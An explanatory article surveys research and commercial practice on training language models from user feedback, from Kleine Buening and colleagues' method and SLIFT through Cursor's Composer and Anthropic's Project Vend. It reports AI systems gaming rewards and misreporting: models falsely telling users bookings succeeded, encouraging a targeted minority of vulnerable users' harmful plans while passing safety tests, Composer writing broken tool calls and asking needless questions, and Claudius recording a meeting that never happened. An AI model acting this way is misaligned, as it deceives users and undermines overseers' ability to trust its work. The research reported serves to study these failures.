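Language models often write a better answer after reading a complaint. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who reports an error in generated code. The model can often work out which part was wrong and suggest a fix. The improvement is normally lost once the conversation is no longer in the model's context, but the researchers found a way to train it into the weights.

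The method shows the model the same conversation twice, once as it stood when the model answered and once with the user's next message added as a hint. Each time, the model computes the probability of every token in its original answer, without writing a new one. Training then makes a token more likely if the hint raised its probability, and less likely if the hint lowered it.

In the paper's example, a user wants a YES or NO answer to whether water is wet. The model answers "YES, water is wet", and the user complains that they asked for YES or NO only. Suppose the model originally gave the comma after "YES" a probability of 60%, but gives it only 5% after reading the complaint. (These figures are invented.) The advantage of the comma is the logarithm of the ratio:

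*advantage = log(0.05 / 0.60) = −2.5*

If the complaint raised the probability of "YES" from 50% to 55%, the advantage of "YES" would be log(0.55 / 0.50), or about +0.1. The update would keep "YES" and discourage the model from adding to it. GRPO would give every token in the answer the same advantage.

The paper states the objective as a loss, which training tries to make as small as possible:

*L(θ) = Σᵢ KL( π(· | x, y₁…yᵢ₋₁) ‖ π̄(· | x, o, y₁…yᵢ₋₁) )*

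Here *x* is the conversation up to the answer, *y* is the answer, *yᵢ* is its *i*-th token and *o* is the user's next message. π is the set of probabilities that the model, with weights θ, gives to each possible next token. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the first set of probabilities is from the second, and the bar means the second set stays fixed during the update. The loss is zero when adding *o* to the model's input doesn't change the probabilities at any point in the answer.

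Kleine Buening and colleagues trained four open models on 14,000 conversations between real users and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. An earlier project had selected these conversations because they contained signs of feedback. The researchers also ran a test with 14,000 conversations chosen at random. The table shows the scores for Qwen3-8B.

| Test | Before training | After conversations with feedback | After random conversations |
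|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (quality of answers) | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
| IFEval (following exact instructions) | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
| ArenaHard (maths and coding) | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
| ArenaHard (creative writing) | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

The gains are small but appear on every test when the conversations contain feedback. The smaller Qwen3-4B improved more on AlpacaEval, from 37.9 to 46.1, but got slightly worse at maths and coding. Imitation can't explain its improvement, because training Qwen3-4B only to copy the logged answers cut its score to 18.9. However, the logged answers came from OpenAI's models, so the open models were learning from users' reactions to another system's answers.

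In a second set of experiments, the models did learn from reactions to their own answers, though the users were simulated. One simulated user liked short, casual summaries suited to beginners. After 50 interactions, a judge preferred the trained model's summaries to the original model's more than 85% of the time, and after 200 interactions more than 95%. When the researchers reversed the user's preferences after 250 interactions, the model's style soon changed to match. Another model learned three compatible preferences one after another without losing the earlier ones. Style is an easy case because the user can see at once whether a summary is short.

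Other work on real conversations has been less encouraging. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) found that training on users' feedback improved scores on MTBench but not on a harder benchmark. When a stronger model used the feedback to rewrite a weaker model's answer, the result was not necessarily better than an answer the stronger model wrote from scratch.

Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove that, under idealised assumptions, their method maximises the user's hidden reward, meaning how much the user values the answer. This is useful if the user knows whether the answer is good, but if a user gratefully accepts a wrong answer, the method would presumably reinforce it. Messages that changed the subject usually had almost no effect, but they sometimes produced a weakly positive signal.

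### Limiting each lesson to the cases it fits

A single reaction can contain several lessons, some of which apply more widely than others. After a failed migration, a user might write that the script has to work for customers with no region, that the column names should be in lowercase, and that the agent should also draft an email to the team. Any user would need the script to work, but another user might prefer column names in capitals.

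*Different Feedback, Different Updates* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes SLIFT, a system that separates such messages into parts. The original model labels each part by comparing it with the task. A part is a "Fix" if every fully valid answer must satisfy it, a "Spec" if it selects among valid answers, and a "Null" if it gives no reliable direction for improving the answer. In the migration example, the working script is a Fix, the lowercase names are a Spec and the email is a Null.

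SLIFT then trains two adapters, the Generalist and the Specialist. The Generalist learns by Kleine Buening and colleagues' method, but is given only the Fixes as a hint. A second term in its loss keeps it close to the original model. The Specialist learns from the Specs. It is given the task and the Generalist's answer, and either leaves the answer alone or writes a short instruction for revising it. A preference therefore affects an answer only when the Specialist judges that the preference applies and isn't already met.

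Li and colleagues tested the system on MemoryBench, where another language model plays the user and reacts to the trained model's own answers. They also tested four memory systems and two ways of retrieving old conversations, none of which changed any weights. The table shows average scores out of 100 on new requests.

| Method | Qwen3-8B | Ministral3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | 49.2 | 49.8 |
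| Best of the six retrieval and memory methods | 49.0 | 49.6 |
| Kleine Buening and colleagues' method | 49.6 | 48.7 |
| SLIFT with the Generalist alone | 51.9 | 51.4 |
| SLIFT with both adapters | 55.9 | 53.2 |

Learning from each message as a whole hardly helped Qwen and made Ministral slightly worse. When both Fixes and Specs went through the Generalist, Ministral scored 51.1, so keeping them apart accounted for part of SLIFT's advantage. The Specialist also had to learn when to leave an answer unchanged. Without examples of such answers, Ministral's score on IFEval fell from 69.7% to 57.6%.

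SLIFT's gains were smaller with real users. After training on 15,000 pieces of real feedback, Ministral improved by 3.8 points on IFEval and 2.5 on AlpacaEval, while its knowledge score barely changed. One likely reason is that the feedback was worse. Li and colleagues had another model check whether the first feedback on each task was relevant, specific and usable, and whether it identified the problem. In MemoryBench, 97.0% of tasks had feedback that met all four criteria, compared with 50.4% in the real conversations. Experiments with simulated users can therefore make learning from feedback look easier than it is.

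### A year of nightly training

SLIFT improved again when Li and colleagues trained it on a second batch of feedback, but two rounds are too few to show what happens to a model that trains every night. Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, studied nightly training with two very small Qwen3 models, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion weights. Training changed an adapter every night and left the main weights frozen. The study included 127 runs, which Kongsilp calls lives, and in most experiments each life lasted between 14 days and a year.

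Most of the experiments took place in WebShop, a simulated online shop. Each day, the 0.6-billion-weight model tried to buy 30 products that matched users' requests. A judge chose the attempts that were good enough to train on, and the software trained the adapter on them overnight, along with some from recent days. This took one to four minutes on a single graphics chip. Every morning, the model was tested on 50 purchases that it never trained on and scored from 0 to 100 by how well the products matched the requests. Its score started at about 13.

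Kongsilp compared different ways of judging the model. One version used the true outcome, which was available in the simulation but often would not be in a real product. Another used the user's stated verdict, which a fixed rule identified without error. In two others, the model judged itself, once with the user's words and once without them. The table shows the average results after two weeks.

| Who chose the lessons | Score on day 14 |
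|---|---|
| The true outcome | 63.2 |
| The user's stated verdict | 41.6 |
| The model itself | 27.0 |
| The model itself, after reading the user's words | 23.1 |
| Nobody (no training) | 14.2 |

At first, the self-judging models improved almost as fast as the model given the true outcome. By day 7, those that didn't read the user's words averaged 55, and those that did averaged 45. By day 14, all nine of these runs had fallen below their day-7 scores. Kongsilp then ran five self-judging models for a year, all of which read the user's words. They peaked at about 52 on day 6, fell back to near their starting level by day 14 and averaged 5 at the end of the year, when three of them scored zero. A single model given the true outcome stayed between 55 and 64 from day 14 to the end of the year.

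Kongsilp also tried four adapter designs, some of which froze earlier lessons or slowed learning, but the models declined with all four. Nightly weight changes alone can't explain the collapse, because the model given the true outcome also changed its weights every night. However, the self-judging models got extra training that this model did not, which may explain some of the gap. When they rejected an attempt, they tried again and trained on the comparison between the two attempts.

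When the model trains on the true outcome, the experiment meets the definition of learning from consequences. The signal came from the model's own purchases, no engineer chose the lessons, and the change lasted for a year and carried over to new requests. But the model learned only the modest skill of completing a purchase. Before training, it bought something in only 19% of exam tasks and usually ran out of steps. By day 14 it bought something in 99% of them, but the products matched the requests no better than before.

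### Polite thanks for failed work

Kongsilp trained a separate model to judge users' reactions so that the shopping model wouldn't judge itself, and kept the separate model frozen so that the shopping model couldn't change how it was judged. The separate model's input included the request and what the user said and did next, but not the purchase. An early version worked fairly well with simulated users who reacted plainly. Four of its five lives scored between 34 and 59 on day 14, with at most seven lessons each.

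The next simulated users behaved more like people. They complained, gave vague replies, moved on without comment or gave up politely. Kongsilp also used a new reader, trained on reactions that a larger model, Qwen3-32B, had labelled. Two of the five lives reached 55 and 57. The other three fell to between 0 and 3 after the first night and never recovered. In one case, the user asked for men's loafers and the model bought nothing. The user said "thank you so much for trying to help me!" and left, and the reader gave the attempt the top score.

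By a rough calculation, a few such mistakes were likely. A new model fails to buy anything in about 24 of its 30 daily attempts, and the simulated user gives up politely after half of these failures, or about 12 times a day. In a later test, the reader mistook 15.8% of give-ups and polite complaints for success. At that rate, the model would learn from about two false lessons on the first night. Each of the three collapsed lives had learned from one to three false lessons. Because true successes were rare and the reader accepted few of them, these mistakes made up most of the training material.

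Kongsilp then built a stricter reader, which first checked whether the user had clearly judged the result. If not, the model learned nothing from the attempt. This reader mistook only 1.0% of give-ups and polite complaints for success, but it missed more real approval. Four of its five lives scored between 53 and 60 on day 14, close to the 63 reached with the true outcome. The fifth collapsed after learning from one polite give-up.

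The four survivors then also declined, to between 9 and 22 by day 60, although at most 10% of their lessons were failures. They had only about two lessons a day, compared with about 20 for the models with the true outcome. This shortage may have caused the decline, although lives with even fewer lessons had held their gains for two weeks with the early reader. Kongsilp suggests testing this by limiting the true-outcome model to two lessons a day.

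Across 97 of the two-week WebShop lives, those with a larger share of failures among their lessons usually ended with lower scores (the rank correlation was −0.81, where −1 would mean they always did). Kongsilp acknowledges that this is partly circular, because a collapsed model produces only failures and so has nothing else to learn from. The first night gives better evidence, because all the models began at about the same level. Seven of the 20 lives with a reader learned from a failed attempt that night, and six of the seven ended at 3 or below. Of the other 13, only one ended below 28, and it had never received a lesson.

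### Customers who cannot see the result

The WebShop users knew whether they had received the right product, but in τ²-bench, a customer-service test, the agent changes bookings and orders in a database that the customer can't see. Kongsilp ran both model sizes on it for 30 days, with Google's Gemini 3 Flash playing the customer. The agents practised on airline and retail tasks and also took exams on telecom tasks, which they never practised. The table shows the share of exam tasks that the larger model completed on the first and last days.

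| Who chose the lessons | Airline | Retail | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|
| The true outcome | 28% → 35% | 11% → 6% | 32% → 10% |
| The strict reader | 25% → 2% | 11% → 3% | 33% → 8% |

With the strict reader, 80% of the lessons were failures that the customer had thanked the agent for. One customer asked the agent to cancel all their upcoming flights. The agent didn't complete the task, but the customer said it was perfect and ended the conversation. The customer really was satisfied, and the reader had understood that correctly. A better reader would have made the same mistake, because nothing in the conversation showed that the agent had failed.

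Training on true outcomes didn't prevent every loss either. About three quarters of those lessons came from airline tasks, where the small models succeeded most often, and performance on telecom tasks fell sharply. This resembles forgetting, but the evidence is weak. The experiment had only three lives per condition and no comparison condition without training. Kongsilp treats changes of less than about 10 points on exams this small as noise.

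All of these results come from very small models and simulated users. A larger model might judge itself better and decay more slowly, but it might still misread polite complaints. Even the 32-billion-weight model that labelled the reactions mistook about half of the sarcastic and politely unhappy ones for approval, although it had written them itself. Real users may be more or less polite than the simulated ones. Kongsilp also designed the WebShop users, and the strict reader's labelling guide included an example almost identical to the message in which the user gave up on the loafers.

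### Training a model to win approval

The small shopping models learned from users' mistaken thanks without having caused the mistakes, but a more capable model can learn to cause them. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. The software collected ratings, trained the model on them, and repeated the cycle with the new version.

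Training on users' approval led the model to hack its reward. In one scenario, it had to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the model admitted the error, so it learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded, or to talk them out of the trip. In conversations modelled on therapy, it learned to encourage users who wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, if they would reward it for agreeing.

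The researchers then made only 2% of the therapy users susceptible in this way. The model learned to recognise them from their background descriptions and encouraged their harmful plans, while giving the other 98% suitable advice. Standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) showed no difference from the original model. Williams and colleagues expect that training separate weights for each user would make the problem worse, because those weights could fit one person's weaknesses even more closely.

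The researchers also tried to prevent the harmful behaviour. Mixing standard safety examples into the training had little effect on it, even when they made up as much as 75% of the data, though it improved the model's scores on the safety tests. Using a second model to remove harmful conversations before training helped in some scenarios. In the booking scenario, this filter stopped the model from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded. But the model learned to steer users away from booking instead, which the filter was less likely to catch.

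Because the users were simulated, these results show what can happen but not how often it will. The researchers designed some users to reward harmful answers. In one scenario, which they describe as unrealistic, users enjoy the harmful action and then rate the model more highly. They argue that the risk remains if even a small minority of real users give such ratings. They found similar behaviour after training Google's Gemma 2 models, the largest of which has 27 billion weights.

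El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, later ran a test without users designed to be vulnerable. They trained two models with 8 billion weights each to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. Twenty simulated people with different personalities chose between pairs of messages, and the models trained on the winners. Another model then checked the new messages for problems such as false claims about a product or invented facts. Problems increased in 18 of 20 comparisons with the untrained models. The two exceptions were for disinformation in Llama's social media posts, which fell under both training methods.

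Some of the increases look larger in relative terms than they are. A 14% rise in misleading sales pitches, for example, was a change from 2.28% to 2.60% of pitches. Disinformation in Qwen's social media posts rose more, from 1.66% to 4.79%. Misleading claims didn't always come with more sales. After one kind of training, Qwen's pitches won almost no more often than before, but the share with false claims rose from 0.91% to 1.43%. El and Zou also checked one result with real people, who preferred the trained Llama model's pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons, so training on simulated approval can make a model more persuasive to people too.

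One possible remedy is to ask users to rate advice later. *RLHS* (2025) points out that users usually rate a chatbot's advice before they know how it turned out, which rewards the chatbot for raising their expectations. Its method, hindsight simulation, collects the rating after simulating what happens when the user acts on the advice, such as whether a product meets their needs. Kleine Buening and colleagues use "hindsight" for the user's next message, which may arrive long before the outcome.

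Kongsilp proposes learning from what users do instead of what they say. A polite customer may thank an agent for the wrong shoes but will probably still return them. Returns, cancellations and edits would provide a signal even when the user says nothing, though often after a delay.

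## Commercial systems retrained on their own use

Some companies already train their products on what users do as well as what they say. Cursor retrains its coding models on how people respond to the models' suggestions, and the new weights can reach users within hours. Unlike most of the experiments, these products have real users, but most of the evidence about how well they learn comes from the companies that sell them.

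### Tay and BlenderBot 3

Microsoft launched a chatbot called Tay on Twitter in March 2016. Fortune (2016) reported that Tay would get smarter as more people talked to it, and that it would record conversations to tailor its speech to each person. Within 24 hours it was posting offensive messages, and Microsoft took it offline.

Microsoft never showed that Tay's weights changed, although the chatbot is a famous warning about letting a model learn from the public. Microsoft's *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016) attributes the incident to a "coordinated attack" that exploited a vulnerability, but doesn't explain what the vulnerability was or how Tay learned. A spokesperson quoted in eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* said users had abused Tay's "commenting skills". Many of the offensive tweets came from people telling Tay to "repeat after me", which may not have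 required any learning. The incident is better evidence that a public chatbot attracts people who want it to misbehave, which is a problem for any system that trains on what its users write.

Meta opened BlenderBot 3 to adults in the United States in August 2022 and described it as an agent that "continually learns". *BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022) explains in a footnote that training would happen in large batches and that "the model is not updated online". The model could store short notes during a conversation, such as "I have a black cat", and retrieve them later, but this did not change its weights.

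Ten months later, Meta described the retrained version, BlenderBot 3x, in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023). Users who agreed to share their data supplied 353,000 conversations and more than 155,000 pieces of feedback on individual messages. About 30% of participants tried to provoke the chatbot or sent toxic messages.

The users' complaints were a poor guide to the chatbot's mistakes. When crowdworkers checked a sample, they rated as good 53% of the messages that users had called nonsensical and 38% of those that users had called off-topic. Praise was more reliable. The crowdworkers agreed with 90% of it, though they also approved of 82.5% of the messages that had received no feedback. The researchers therefore trained a reward model on both the crowdworkers' judgements and the users' feedback, and used it to make good responses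 more likely and bad ones less likely. Evaluators rated 94.4% of BlenderBot 3x's responses as good, compared with 85.3% for BlenderBot 3. The model line had improved with experience, but paid workers had made many of the judgements about what it should learn from.

### Training on hearts

Meta later tried a simpler signal, the heart that users of its Meta AI chatbot can give a response. About one message in a thousand gets one. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model on a million examples to predict which responses would get a heart. They then trained a 70-billion-weight Llama model on a mix of scores for predicted hearts, helpfulness and safety. They chose hearts partly because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be using the chatbot in the second week.

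The researchers tested three versions on real users, with at least a million prompts each. The versions differed only in how much weight training gave to hearts.

| Weight on hearts | Hearts received | Helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase means that about 128 messages in every 100,000 received a heart instead of 100. The trained models had a more cheerful tone, and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. But users often give a heart at the end of a conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have one. The model with the highest weight on hearts learned to end conversations for no reason, and it repeatedly said goodbye to one user who typed gibberish.

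The reward model was also bad at distinguishing true answers from false ones, and it sometimes marked down proper refusals. Users' reactions had made lasting changes to the chatbot's behaviour, so this is learning from consequences. But the chatbot learned how to get hearts, which overlaps only partly with being useful.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had a more public failure with an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. It finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

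The training had included a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI says a thumbs-down is often useful because it usually means something went wrong, but that users can also favour agreeable answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that this signal, together with changes involving memory and newer data, had weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. The ratings may therefore be only part of the cause.

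OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model before release seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI launched the update because of the users' positive reactions. None of the release tests specifically measured sycophancy, and testing whether users like a model is unlikely to reveal it.

Two days after the release, OpenAI's staff could see from early use and users' feedback that something was wrong. They changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the software puts into the model's context, which reduced much of the harm. The next day they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The faulty model didn't learn from its mistake before they replaced it.

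OpenAI said in an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and planned to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That might help with flattery that users later regret. But the feedback would take longer to arrive, and users can stay satisfied with wrong advice for a long time.

### Cursor Tab

Programmers can often judge a suggestion better than chatbot users can judge advice, because they can read the code and run it. Cursor's Tab model predicts the next change a programmer will make, and the programmer accepts the prediction by pressing the Tab key. The model handles more than 400 million requests a day, so Cursor collects many accepted and rejected suggestions.

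Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain how the company trains on them. In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the average reward for showing a suggestion is

*0.75 × p − 0.25 × (1 − p) = p − 0.25*

The model should show a suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance, which is worth +0.15 on average, but not one with a 10% chance, which is worth −0.15. Training on the reward pushes the model towards showing only suggestions with more than a 25% chance of acceptance, without anyone having to program in that threshold. The actual reward is more complicated and also takes account of a suggestion's size.

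The method requires user reactions to the current version of the model. After an update, the old data comes from a slightly different model. Before each update, Cursor therefore releases the latest checkpoint to users and collects their reactions, which takes 1.5 to 2 hours.

The Tab model that Cursor released in September 2025 made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. Suppose users accepted 30 of the old model's 100 suggestions. If the 28% is relative to the old rate, the new model would make 79 suggestions, and users would still accept about 30 but reject 49 instead of 70. On these figures, the model mostly learned when to show nothing, so programmers are distracted less but don't get more code they want.

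A high acceptance rate can also be misleading. GitHub's *The road to better completions* reports that focusing heavily on acceptance for its rival product, Copilot, could favour many short, simple suggestions. GitHub now also measures how much of the accepted text stays in the code.

### Composer's five-hour cycle

Composer is Cursor's model for completing whole coding tasks, such as writing and testing a database migration. Like other coding agents, it learns mainly in simulated environments. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues argue in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* for training on real use, because the person directing the agent is much harder to simulate than a computer. Federico Cassano of Cursor adds in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that the model can sometimes tell when an environment is fake and behaves differently there.

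In 2026, Cursor described a cycle of training on real sessions that it calls real-time reinforcement learning.

1. Software in the code editor records how users respond to the current checkpoint. Cursor collects billions of tokens from these interactions and converts the responses into rewards.
2. The training system uses the rewards to work out a change to all the model's weights, and applies it.
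3. Cursor runs the new checkpoint through a set of tests, including its own CursorBench, to check that it hasn't become significantly worse at anything they cover.
4. If the results are good, Cursor releases the checkpoint to users and begins again.

The whole cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions in a day. Individual reactions are noisy, and the method needs large batches of them to make progress. Because the cycle is short, nearly all the data comes from the version being trained. Jackson and colleagues say that training on older data would be more likely to keep reinforcing a behaviour after it had stopped helping.

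Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 on real users and reported these changes.

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Agent's edits that stay in the code | +2.28% |
| Dissatisfied follow-up messages | −3.13% |
| Latency (waiting time) | −10.3% |

All the measures improved, but Cursor is reporting on its own product and gives no sample sizes, margins of error or starting rates. If 80% of edits stayed in the code before and the change is relative, the new figure would be about 82%. The measures probably also overlap with the user reactions that the training rewards, so they are weaker evidence of qualities that users don't notice. For example, an edit may stay in the code only because nobody has found its fault yet.

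Independent tests can't show how much this training contributes, because they score the finished model. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, reports that a later version, Composer 2.5, came third on an independent index of coding agents, behind Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. The training changes it describes were to the simulated practice, where Cursor used 25 times as many artificial tasks as for Composer 2 and added written hints when the model made a mistake, such as calling the wrong tool. Training on real use therefore seems to supplement simulated practice rather than replace it.

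### Broken tool calls and needless questions

Composer learned two ways to avoid bad scores without doing better work. The first involved tool calls, the commands it uses to read files or run programs. Cursor originally left an example out of the training data if the model wrote a call that the software couldn't carry out. Training therefore penalized failed attempts at hard tasks but never broken calls, and the model learned to write broken calls on tasks it would probably fail. Cursor corrected this by including broken calls as negative examples.

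In the second case, Composer learned to ask questions instead of making risky edits. Part of the reward depended on the edits that Composer made, so it received no penalty for code that it didn't write. Suppose, using invented figures, that a good edit earns 1, a bad edit earns −1 and a question earns 0. An edit with a 40% chance of being good then earns −0.2 on average, so asking a question scores better. Asking is sensible when the request is unclear, but Composer also asked when the request was clear and the edit was risky. Nothing in the reward pushed it back towards editing, and the share of responses with edits fell sharply. Cursor noticed the decline in its monitoring and changed the reward until the rate stabilised.

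Tab's reward also gives a score of 0 for doing nothing. That works for Tab because a programmer who sees no suggestion can keep typing, but doing nothing doesn't help someone who has asked for a migration.

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is harder to get away with in real use. A model that cheats in a simulation just gets a higher score, but real users want their work done and will complain. Each hack then works like a bug report that helps Cursor improve the training. This is a fair account of how the company finds problems, but both hacks exploited gaps between users' reactions and the reward, and they continued until people at Cursor closed those gaps. Javed's objection that people remain the bottleneck in building simulations applies here too, because people have to keep repairing the reward.

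### What happens to one user's failed migration

Suppose Composer writes the faulty migration from the first section, the database rejects it and the user complains. Composer can use the error message and the complaint for the rest of the session, but its weights don't change immediately. Cursor may deploy a new checkpoint five hours later, and could release more than 30 by the following week.

If we treat this line of checkpoints as the learner, it does well on the five questions. The signal comes from the model's own actions. Comparing checkpoints on real users gives a rough measure of the gain, though other changes between versions could affect the results. The change stays in the weights until later updates overwrite it, and it carries over to new sessions and users. The developer turns the signal into an update through a largely automated process that takes hours. If we instead treat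 the agent that made the mistake as the learner, it has only its context and whatever notes it saved.

The delay varies greatly between products.

| System | Signal from users | Time between updates |
|---|---|---|
| BlenderBot 3 | Ratings that crowdworkers helped to interpret | About ten months before the retrained version |
| GPT-4o in ChatGPT | Thumbs up and down, among many other signals | Five major updates in about a year |
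| Cursor Tab | Accepted and rejected suggestions | 1.5 to 2 hours |
| Composer | Responses to the agent's work | As little as five hours |

Even with fast updates, the model may not learn from this particular failure. If the session contributed 100,000 tokens to a batch of 2 billion, it would make up one part in 20,000, so the model would learn the lesson only if many other sessions contained it too. That is quite likely here, because leaving a required field empty causes the same error in any company's database.

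A lesson specific to one user is more likely to be lost when feedback from many users is pooled. Suppose one company wants column names in lowercase and most others want capitals. A pooled update could still serve everyone if it taught the model to follow the style of the existing code. But if the company's rule isn't visible in the code, the model will follow the majority's preference. This is the problem behind Javed's complaint about having to fight with 100,000 other people over what a model learns.

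Cursor is exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations or types of work. Such a version could learn a rule that most other customers don't share, but it would have fewer user reactions to learn from. Jackson and colleagues say the method needs large batches, so it may not work for a small company, let alone a single user. Longer tasks could make the shortage worse. Composer now usually gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, but an agent that works alone for several hours will get it less often. Cursor expects that feedback to be clearer, because the user will be judging a finished result.

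### Customer data that developers don't train on

Developers can't learn from every failure, because they promise not to train on some of their customers' data. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it began keeping all traffic on that model, and on others of similar or greater ability, for 30 days. It deletes almost all of this data afterward. The policy covers business customers, including those who reach the model through another company's platform. Anthropic says it won't use the data to train new Claude models or for any purpose unrelated to safety.

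If Fable 5 writes a faulty migration for a business, the record that Anthropic keeps under this policy can't help the next Claude model avoid the error. Anthropic can use the record to find new attacks and reduce false alarms from its safety filters, so the filters can improve through use even though the model doesn't learn from the same data.

Promises like this protect trade secrets and personal information, but they remove some of the most useful evidence. A business that runs an agent on its own database can see whether the work succeeded, which a casual chatbot conversation often doesn't show. A developer can still hear about a type of failure and simulate it, as long as it doesn't use the protected records.

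### Leading general models in December 2026

No leading general model is publicly known to update its weights while it serves users. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative says that deployed Claude and GPT models learn nothing from their conversations, and Transformer says the same of frontier models in general. In February 2026, S&P Global found that most deployed generative AI systems don't update their weights in use. In November, *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* still described its self-editing model as an exception to the normal practice of freezing weights.

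This evidence is limited because most of these sources describe the industry as a whole, and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that developers reveal little about how often they update their models. A company could in principle release small updates to a chatbot every day without telling its users. Even then, each user would be talking to a fixed checkpoint, as Composer's users do.

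Customers can sometimes get weights adapted to their own work. Google's Vertex AI platform, for example, lets them train an adapter for its Gemini models, according to Transformer. But the customer has to supply training data and start a training run, so the adapter doesn't learn from mistakes automatically. S&P Global notes that feedback can also improve the software around a model, by refining the model's instructions or how information is retrieved. Research groups have gone further. Nvidia, for instance, published a method of test-time training, but that doesn't show that any commercial model works this way.

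Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted that "continual learning gets solved in a satisfying way" in 2026. With less than a month of the year left, no released general model keeps adding skills to its weights as it works while retaining the old ones, which is the ambitious reading of the forecast. But the forecast leaves "satisfying" undefined, and someone who thinks long contexts and good notes are enough could cite this year's large improvements on ARC-AGI-3.

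Bing Liu, a computer scientist who wrote a textbook on continual learning, described a stricter standard to Transformer. A system would have to collect its own training data from new experiences, work out what problem it was trying to solve, and add what it learned without overwriting old memories. Composer comes closest to meeting the first requirement, because its training data comes from its own work. Cursor's engineers still decide what counts as success, and the company tests each checkpoint for lost skills because training doesn't guarantee that the model will keep them.

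## Case reports and surveys of AI at work

Cursor can retrain Composer every few hours, but a business that uses another company's model can usually change only the model's instructions, tools and notes. Several public trials have followed such agents for weeks or months, each in a single workplace. The same situations keep coming up, so an agent has many chances to repeat a mistake. But nobody ran a second copy of the business with the agent's memory removed, so the trials are better evidence of which mistakes came back than of why they did.

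### The discounts that came back

In spring 2025, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. Staff from its partner Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, restocked the fridge and acted as the wholesaler. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend*, the agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over Slack. It had tools for keeping notes because the shop's full history would have been too long for its context window.

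Customers soon talked Claudius into giving them discount codes. One employee questioned the point of a 25% discount for Anthropic staff when 99% of the customers were Anthropic staff. Claudius called this an excellent point. After more discussion, it announced that it would simplify its prices and eliminate the codes, but within days it was offering them again.

Claudius may have lost track of its decision to end discounts, or it may have overridden that decision when the next customer asked for one. Better notes would help in the first case but not necessarily in the second. Anthropic doesn't report what the notes contained when the discounts returned. Anthropic suspects that training Claude to be a helpful assistant made it too willing to grant requests, but also calls learning and memory "substantial challenges" in the experiment.

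Other corrections had no effect even at the time. When a customer pointed out that Claudius was charging $3.00 for Coke Zero next to a staff fridge that held the same drink for free, Claudius didn't change course. It also priced metal cubes without researching them, sometimes below what it had paid, and the shop lost money over the month.

Claudius did act on some advice. When an employee suggested taking pre-orders for unusual items, it announced a "Custom Concierge" service to do so. Following this suggestion meant doing more for customers, whereas ending the discounts meant refusing them something. This difference fits Anthropic's explanation about helpfulness, though two examples are too few to confirm it.

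The notes were also unreliable. For a day or so, Claudius claimed to be a person and promised to deliver products while wearing a blue blazer. It then recorded in its notes a meeting that never took place, in which Anthropic's security team told it that this was an April Fool's joke. Claudius gave staff this explanation and went back to normal, so the false note did no obvious harm. But a false note about a supplier or a debt could have misled it for weeks.

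### Newer models, better records and compulsory checks

The shop did much better in its second phase, which Anthropic describes in a December 2025 *Project Vend* report. Claudius now ran on Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5, and weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared. The business also expanded to New York and London.

Anthropic and Andon Labs had changed much more than the model. They gave Claudius software for tracking customers, suppliers and orders. The inventory system now always showed what each item had cost, so Claudius no longer had to keep track of the figure or look it up before quoting a price. Claudius could also set reminders, compare suppliers in a web browser and collect payment before placing an order.

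One of the most effective changes in the second phase was an instruction requiring Claudius to check prices and delivery times with its research tools before answering a request for a new product. In the first phase, it had often answered with a low price and an optimistic delivery date. Under the new procedure, prices rose and delivery times got longer, but both became more realistic. Anthropic compares such procedures to institutional memory, which helps employees avoid common mistakes. The lesson came from Claudius's own failures, but people identified it and wrote it into the instructions.

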